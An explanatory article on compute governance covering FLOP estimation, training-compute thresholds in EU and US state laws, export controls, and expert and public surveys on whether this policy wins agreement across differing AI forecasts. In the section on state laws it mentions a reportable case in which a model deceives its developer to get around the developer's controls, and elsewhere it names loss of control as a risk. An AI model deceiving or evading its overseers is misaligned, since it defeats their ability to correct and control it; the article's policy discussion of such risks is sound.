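# Compute governance as a claimed point of agreement, and the views that reject it

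## What compute governance is and why compute was chosen

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and computing power that AI systems need. Governments already do this when they restrict the sale of advanced chips to rival countries or place legal duties on the developers of very large models. Researchers have also proposed building controls into the chips themselves. Supporters often present compute governance as a policy that people can back whatever they expect AI to become. Its opponents include defenders of freely downloadable models, critics of concentrated power, and people who think better algorithms will make computing power a poor thing to regulate.

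*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains that "compute" refers to both the hardware used to develop and run AI systems and the amount of calculation that hardware performs. The usual unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many of these steps that totals are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. The article likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a different quantity, but the two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are nearly identical.

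Developers use compute at two stages. In training, they run huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In inference, they run the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular service produces answers for hundreds of millions of people, so its inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute many times over.

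### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

In 2020 Ben Buchanan, a scholar of technology and security, used the term "AI triad" for the technical inputs of a modern AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people matter too, but mostly because they improve these inputs. The argument for governing compute rests on two independent claims: that compute largely determines what the most advanced ("frontier") models can do, and that governments can control it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for both in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and later work still relies on their paper.

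Their evidence for the importance of compute is partly historical. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing about 350 million times in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double over that period, so developers made up the difference by spending more on chips, and they kept doing so because it worked. Researchers had also found scaling laws, under which a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together. Performance on particular tasks is much less regular and can jump without warning, so a FLOP count is a better guide to a model's general capability than to whether it has a specific dangerous skill.

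For the claim that governments can get hold of compute, Sastry and colleagues point to four properties.

Chips are detectable, at least in the quantities that frontier training requires. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Facilities of this kind need building permits and grid connections, and most are visible from above. But a state could put a data centre underground, and a satellite image of a building does not show what the computers inside are doing, or even whether they are doing AI work.

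Chips are also excludable: whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A developer must either own chips or rent time on them over the internet from a cloud provider, which can end the rental. Two people also cannot use the same processing capacity at once. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a dataset or algorithm can easily make another. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm as an example of how hard algorithms are to contain.

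Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. An inspector can count chips, and their speed, memory and networking capacity are known specifications. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, had earlier contrasted compute with data on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). A dataset can be measured in gigabytes, but a gigabyte of Wikipedia and a gigabyte of Reddit differ greatly in value to a developer, and there is no agreed measure of quality.

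Finally, advanced chips come from a very concentrated supply chain. In the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knew how to make. In the interview, Heim said that excludability and quantifiability are fundamental features of compute, whereas concentration is a "state of affairs" in the industry that could change.

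Sastry and colleagues also used their own judgement to grade compute, data, algorithms and talent as high, medium or low on each property. Compute was graded high on all four properties, and no other input was graded high on any. They rated algorithms as hard to detect and to withhold. They rated data as equally hard to detect, with the most scattered sources. Talent was graded medium on everything except quantifiability, where it came last.

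The proposals cover specialised AI chips in data centres, which Heim guessed were less than 1% of all chips. They leave out phones, laptops and games consoles, so a government would not have to watch every computer.

Compute governance regulates an ingredient of AI, whereas most industries answer for the harm their finished products do. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well, but think they would come too late for the worst risks. A dangerous model is hardest to hide during training. Once trained, a single copy runs on relatively few chips, so if the developer publishes the model or a thief takes it, the authorities have little chance of finding every copy. Even small-scale use could do great damage, since one person with one copy might design a pathogen.

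*The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives a less flattering history of the same choice. It says officials took up compute because it suited the export-control system they already had, and because they could count things instead of settling the contested question of which uses of AI amount to weapons. Buchanan had also offered them a strategic motive, since advanced chips gave the United States an advantage over its rivals that data and algorithms did not. This history is compatible with the case made by Sastry and colleagues, who acknowledge that ease of measurement is a large part of compute's appeal and that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. But it does mean that the four properties are reasons to think a policy is workable, and that they don't settle whether it targets the right thing or who should run it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is concerned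 with collective ownership, observes that a resource so easy to meter and deny is easy for states and corporations to control.

The properties are also those of today's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the case for governing compute but cautions that AI development could come to need different types of chip.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

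Anyone who wants to regulate by training compute needs a way of working it out. The standard estimate for language models is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the "forward pass", the model makes a prediction, using each of its N parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The "backward pass" then calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add the two passes to get 6N operations per token.

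Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is close to this example. It has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the texts, but this makes little difference here. Erben and colleagues' detailed calculation for this model came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differed from the simple estimate by about 6%.

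A model's size alone is a bad guide to its training compute, because "mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the formula to a range of recent models, including Trinity Large. That model has 400 billion parameters in total, as many as the model in the example, and its developers trained it on slightly more data. But only 13 billion parameters are active at a time, so its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth as much as the model in the example.

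Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run, and the share of that top speed the chips achieved in practice, typically between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for the Llama model, each capable of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, they would take a little over two months to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because a company can report its chip-hours without revealing how it designed its model. The method also connects the physical property to the legal one, because anyone who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the most compute it could have used for training.

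### The four instruments

A training-compute threshold places legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the duties include notifying the European Commission, testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

A reporting rule can require developers, owners of large computing clusters or cloud providers to tell a government or the public about large training runs, data centres, customers or safety practices. It does not itself forbid any training. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and President Trump later revoked, had provisions for all three groups.

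Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they ship chips abroad or let certain foreign customers use them. The US controls of October 2022 also covered the equipment for making advanced chips, so they applied to toolmakers as well as chip designers.

A hardware mechanism is a feature of a chip or data centre that lets others locate, meter, verify or stop its use. Chip designers would have to build it in, and data-centre operators would have to leave it intact. Proposals include chips that store samples of their calculations for later inspection, and physical limits on how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts such mechanisms by feasibility.

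### A policy with an expected end date

Even in 2023, people who favoured compute governance did not expect it to work forever. According to the written summary of Heim's interview, training a dangerous model might no longer require a supercomputer after "a decade or two". In the conversation, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested a shorter era of five or ten years.

Both were extrapolating from the falling cost of training. Wiblin asked when a private individual might be able to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for $100,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the original cost at over $100 million, so the price would have to fall about a thousandfold, or ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every year and that cheaper hardware halves the price of compute every two years. Together these give three halvings every two years, so the fall would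 take just under seven years, though Heim said seven or eight.

Heim did not believe it would happen that fast. He said the figure for algorithms came from image recognition and might not hold for language models, new ideas might become harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Chip memory was also growing more slowly than chip speed, and large models need a lot of memory. Wiblin replied that such obstacles would delay exponential trends by only a few years, and that plenty of organisations could afford $1 million or $10 million and would get there sooner.

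Wiblin thought that once ordinary people could get the hardware for powerful models, governments would have to either police or centralise computing far more heavily or accept that those models would spread to everyone. Heim replied that the advances that let an amateur match last year's best model also let the richest developers build a better one. The most capable systems would therefore stay in relatively few hands, and he hoped their owners could use them to defend against less capable ones. Limits on compute would delay the spread of dangerous models while those defences were developed.

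## The claim of agreement and the evidence for it

People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree about compute, but "agree" can mean several things. Two people agree on belief when they expect the same future for the same reasons. They agree on action when they support the same measure, whatever each expects. Or they may agree only that a subject is important.

People can agree that a subject matters without committing themselves to much. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked about 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected of AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, report that the experts disagreed on almost everything except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming. More than 80% also gave a low score when rating how coherent AI governance would be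 on a scale from zero to a hundred, according to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. A supporter of a worldwide cap on training runs and an opponent of any cap could both have given those answers.

Supporters of compute governance claim that people agree on what to do, even if they disagree about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement." Judges can agree on who wins a case without sharing a theory of the constitution, and governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such agreements are useful when people have to act before a dispute is likely to be resolved.

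The idea entered AI policy in 2021, in a proposal for cooperation between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about far more capable future systems. It suggested four areas where the two groups might work together: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and the manipulation of citizens. Compute was not among them, but two of the proposal's warnings apply to it. People who agree without examining their reasons may not know what would end their agreement. They may also have agreed only on a phrase like "responsible AI", which requires no particular policy.

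Both warnings can be turned into a test of whether a person still supports the same instrument, at the same strength, when the forecast changes. The instrument matters because someone can favour reporting rules and oppose export controls, though both count as compute governance. Strength matters because the same FLOP threshold could trigger either a duty to notify the government of a training run or a ban on the run. A measure that fails the test may still be good, since sensible people change their policies when they learn more, but its supporters can't say that it suits everyone whatever their forecast.

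### The forecasts that matter

Five forecasts seem most likely to change someone's mind about compute.

- How soon powerful AI comes. Heim expected limits on compute to work for a decade or two at most. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2050 has less reason to pay for them now.
- How abruptly it comes. If abilities grow gradually, governments can watch for harms and regulate particular uses. If they jump, rules that apply before or during training look more valuable.
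- How fast algorithms improve. The faster they do, the sooner a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than any fixed threshold covers.
- How long the US lead over China in compute lasts. Export controls are meant to preserve it, and they have less to offer once China can make enough good chips of its own.
- Which danger is worst. A person who most fears misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, may want limits on every developer. Someone worried about misuse may care more about keeping models away from criminals. And for someone who fears that a government or company will use AI to seize power, central control of compute could be part of the danger.

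### A joint essay by two opposed camps

The best direct evidence comes from people who hold opposite views on several of these forecasts. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far surpasses human abilities. The same month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", in which they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

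That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, along with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini drafted an essay from conversations there and elsewhere, and the authors on both sides rewrote it until it represented their views. It appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay makes eleven points:

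1. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next decade.
3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
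5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.
7. AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments must build the capacity to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
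11. A secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The first five are mostly agreements about belief. Most of the rest are agreements about action, some of them fairly specific. The authors want developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test models during and at the end of training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers.

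"AI 2027" predicts that automated research will produce an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data. But both sides think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so both want companies to publish what their latest systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. People with very different forecasts do seem to agree on this kind of reporting rule.

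None of the eleven points endorses a training-compute threshold, controls on chips, or a hardware mechanism. This omission is weak evidence that the group disagreed about such measures. Each author had to be satisfied with the text, so a single objection could have kept a measure out, but compute may also never have come up, or the group may have thought it too detailed for a short essay. Narayanan and Kapoor's other work gives some reason to suspect disagreement, because they argue there that making society resilient to AI is preferable to restricting who can build it. Compute measures were at least not so obviously acceptable to both sides that the group included them.

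The eighth point could still involve a compute threshold. A law that places duties on "frontier" developers has to define the term, and legislators have often defined it by training FLOP. The authors do not say whether they would accept that definition.

The essay also reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved their forecasts for strong AGI later. Their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when "AI 2027" came out, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by November. The essay still presents its policy points as sensible whatever the timeline.

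All the authors on both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Whether AI's work in mathematics refutes this forecast depends on whether mathematics counts as science, and on how much of that work AI did without human direction.

Mathematics is also a special case, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow progress mainly because they thought it required feedback from the real world, which a proof doesn't need. AI could therefore make discoveries in mathematics well before it does in a laboratory science without contradicting their reasoning. The essay's case for audits and disclosure doesn't depend on the forecast.

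### Surveys of experts

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a survey commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. The think tank invited 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about "longtermist" AI governance, which gives great weight to AI's effects on the far future, and 107 replied. The survey asked about "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but broader than a particular project.

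Anyone with the link can open the results, but Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow a policy on sharing them. That makes the findings poor evidence in a public argument, where opponents need to be free to quote and challenge them. The respondents also came from a field already concerned with extreme risks, so even a unanimous answer would not show that defenders of open models or people who expect slow progress agree. The replies date from the first weeks after the US chip controls of October 2022, before anyone could have seen much of the controls' effect.

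A newer survey covered a wider range of people and included direct questions about compute. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. In autumn 2024, 166 took part and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

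Of the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute. They tended to reject a single compute threshold, with an average of −0.53, and widely agreed that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The most popular statement, averaging 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Verifiability is one of the main attractions of counting FLOP, yet the experts disagreed about whether to use compute thresholds.

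Schuett and colleagues also asked about a milder use of compute thresholds, which is to pick out systems that need further scrutiny. Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree, averaging 0.79, while those from companies leaned slightly against, at −0.17. The company averages may come from only twelve people, since every one reported in this comparison is a multiple of one twelfth. The gap could reflect business interests as easily as different forecasts. The survey did not include a question about how the experts' answers would change if AI came later or algorithms improved faster.

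An open consultation alongside the survey drew 45 participants and gives a better idea of their reasons. Nineteen said that compute lets regulators assess a system before it is built or released, because it is a rough guide to capability. Twenty-five said it was an imperfect guide to risk, and 14 said that thresholds could quickly go out of date. Most participants supported a weak version of the instrument, with 26 wanting compute thresholds combined with other kinds of threshold. Only three thought compute thresholds sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them.

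Reporting also does better in another expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which covered four kinds of risk, from biological and chemical weapons to discrimination. Its results favoured mandatory reporting and independent oversight, neither of which requires a regulator to count FLOP.

### Polls of the American public

Polls have mainly covered export controls, and most of the responses are favourable. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,023 likely voters on June 18, 2026. A month earlier, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. The table shows support for the three bills in the first poll and for a complete ban in the second.

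| Measure | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act: stronger congressional oversight of chip exports to countries of concern | 66% | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| MATCH Act: allies must match US controls on chipmaking equipment | 63% | 59% | 50% | 77% |
| Chip Security Act: exporters must add checks and report signs of diversion | 60% | 57% | 54% | 68% |
| No sales of AI chips to China | 58% | 50% | 55% | 67% |

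The wording of the first poll probably raised support for the bills. The question in the AI Policy Institute's *Crosstabs AIPI National Export Controls* (2026) describes what the Chip Security Act would do and asks whether people support it, without mentioning a cost or an argument against it. Two-thirds of the same voters put keeping powerful AI from adversaries above encouraging innovation. But few people would want to arm "America's enemies", which is how the option described those adversaries, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Toplines AIPI National Export Controls* (2026).

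YouGov gave respondents arguments for and against selling chips to China, and offered a compromise in which China could buy chips a year or two behind the best. A third chose the compromise, and 9% would sell China the most advanced chips. So 91% wanted some restriction, but only 58% wanted a complete ban. Support for a complete ban was much higher among baby boomers (69%) than among Generation Z (39%).

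Supporters of a complete ban disagreed about why they wanted it. Asked to pick the best argument, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, 18% chose the theft of American technology, and 17% chose the race for AI leadership, while 21% thought none of the arguments were good. Half of Democrats wanted the ban, but only 39% thought winning the AI race was at least somewhat important, so at least 11% of Democrats supported the ban without thinking the race even somewhat important.

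Here people with different beliefs agree on what to do, and they support a strong measure. But the question began with the statement that the United States was "far ahead of China" in AI chips. American Compass did not ask what people would want if that lead disappeared, the prospect most likely to change their minds about export controls.

Many people may also have no settled opinion. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports an April 2025 poll of 1,000 adults about policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies such as AI. 40% approved, 17% disapproved, and 44% chose the option "neither approve nor disapprove". The question was broader than those of 2026 and was asked a year earlier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but opponents were a small minority in both years.

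The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows more clearly how support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. When 1,007 likely voters had to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. The poll also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with Democrats and Republicans five points apart. The widest party gap was on export controls for AI hardware and software, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported.

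One poll did ask people to accept an unwelcome consequence. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead as a result. The question concerned regulation in general, but a similar one about a particular compute measure would come close to the test set out above.

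### The case that compute measures help in many futures

A measure can be useful in many possible futures even if few people have noticed its value. Policymakers are looking for such measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress and a group of experts discussed "no-regrets" actions to prepare for AI misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

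*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the most developed argument for compute governance. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, and think that building superhuman AI soon would probably lead to human extinction. Their research agenda arranges about 400 questions around four possible responses by the world's governments. The ratings in the table are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

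| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
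| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt that could last for decades, but they accept that there is not enough political will for one. Their main request is for an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects anywhere if they decided to. They argue that this should be uncontroversial, because building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. Even people who doubt that AI will escape human control could want the same monitoring and enforcement powers against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

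Compute matters in most of the scenarios. Governments would need to monitor chips to enforce a halt. An American national project would include export controls to keep China behind. Threats of sabotage work best when countries can see one another's projects, which is easier while frontier training takes many thousands of chips. In a table of their most important questions, the authors mark trends in compute requirements as relevant to all four scenarios, and the monitoring of known compute as relevant to all except Light-Touch.

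But people who favour different scenarios can find the same instrument useful without agreeing about anything else. A government could use its knowledge of where chips are to verify a halt or to win a race, and Barnett and Scher call the national project reckless. Someone who supports chip monitoring to beat China may stop supporting it, or want it only for other countries, if the proposal includes inspecting American data centres.

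Another difficulty is how strong the measure is. The authors say that many people support emergency powers against an AI system or project that has become an urgent danger, but that these powers are not enough. They want to be able to hold back AI development everywhere for as long as it takes to make it safe, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty for this purpose. Someone who mainly fears misuse could accept the emergency powers but reject the moratorium, while someone who mainly fears a seizure of power might reject both. The authors acknowledge that an Off Switch could be abused for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and shared enforcement could reduce the risk.

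They also list "How viable is compute governance?" among their most important open questions, so even its committed supporters do not assume it will keep working.

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has taken a different approach to finding common ground. It set up its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI amid disputes over timelines, capabilities and risks, and the center aims to find analysis that both sides can use. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and an international security order stable enough for them to build it.

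In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a Chinese summary of the paper written for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Yuan (2026) highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures where they lose their "capacity for self-determination". Both governments could readily accept that aim. It is much easier to agree on than MIRI's Off Switch, largely because it leaves the means open. One government could endorse it and still refuse every chip inspection, while another could cite it as the reason for inspections.

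In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. It would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of AI. They say their strategy is not meant to win the race to advanced AI or to restrict its pace. Someone unsure about the future could choose this strategy over an Off Switch because it keeps options open, which is the same reason MIRI gives for building an Off Switch.

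## Training-compute thresholds and reporting rules

The compute laws passed so far require much less of developers than an Off Switch would. None of them limits the size of a training run. They only require developers above a training-compute threshold to give the authorities certain information and take some precautions. If people with very different forecasts can accept any part of compute governance, it is probably these rules, since they place little burden on developers and forbid almost nothing.

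### From an estimate to a legal duty

A developer first estimates its training compute. Both methods described earlier work before training begins, because the developer can use its planned figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* depends on such advance estimates, because it covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use enough compute to exceed the threshold, as well as those that have finished.

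The developer also needs to know which operations count. Most usually happen in pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The New York and Illinois laws count both of these later stages. A recital, or explanatory passage, at the start of the EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces.

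In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler advised lawmakers to count only pretraining compute. Researchers had derived the scaling laws from pretraining compute, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so remeasuring compute each time would be impractical. The state laws that followed all counted more than pretraining.

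The developer then compares its estimate with the legal threshold. The two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of two, but Heim and Koessler did not think the details critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months. A company racing to build the largest model will soon be far above the threshold by either method, but the difference matters more for a company that wants to stay just below it.

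Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, but the developer can contest this by arguing in its notification that the model is an exception. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The definitions in the New York and Illinois laws contain neither kind of exception.

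Once the EU presumption applies, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

### The current lines

The table includes President Biden's 2023 executive order as history.

| Law | Threshold | What developers report, and to whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | That a model has crossed the line, and any serious incidents, to the European Commission | Notification within two weeks; incidents without undue delay |
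| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents and, for large developers, summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months; in force from January 1, 2027 |
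| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Incidents to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General; summaries to the agency | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures and results of safety tests, to the Department of Commerce | On an ongoing basis, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

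Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the state laws as one regulatory template because they are so alike. All three have two tiers of developers. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage.

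The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds its own requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they are complying. The act's framework duty also starts in 2028.

The New York and Illinois laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a model's parameters counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer in either state therefore has no duty under the incident rule to report a stolen frontier model until someone is hurt. Sastry and colleagues wanted rules to apply earlier, during training, largely because nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. By contrast, if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even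 if nobody is harmed.

Europe has heavier penalties than New York or Illinois. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little to a company that spends far more on a training run. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have until January 1 to register.

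### The example model under each law

The example model from the background section took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so a developer offering the model in Europe would have to notify the Commission. It is only 36% of the American threshold, so none of the three state laws would apply, however rich the developer, and Biden's order would not have applied either. Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below every threshold in the table.

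Suppose the developer trains the same model on three times as much data, or 45 trillion tokens. The total becomes 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which crosses the compute threshold in all three states, and the developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would have to provide the transparency report and the incident reports. A company with $5 billion would also need the safety framework, the quarterly summaries and, in Illinois, the audit.

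The developer could also cross the American threshold without more pretraining data, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward it. Starting from 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need to use another 6.4 × 10^25 on them, or nearly 1.8 times what it used for pretraining.

The rules can apply even to models that a developer does not release. The state laws require large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU Act may also apply to models they never release.

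### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast these totals up to the end of 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

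| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, because they expected other uses such as inference to take a larger share. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total.

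The real counts for 2020 to 2023 all fall within the 90% ranges. Kumar and Manning take this as considerable evidence that the forecast will hold, but it is weaker evidence than that because they fitted their forecasting model to data from the same years. Their dataset also includes only well-known models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low. But the EU will not regulate every model in the count, since developers offer some of them only outside the EU.

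Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) similarly projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models had crossed that threshold. If that is right, growth has been slower than Kumar and Manning's median, although outsiders may be missing models whose developers no longer publish their training compute.

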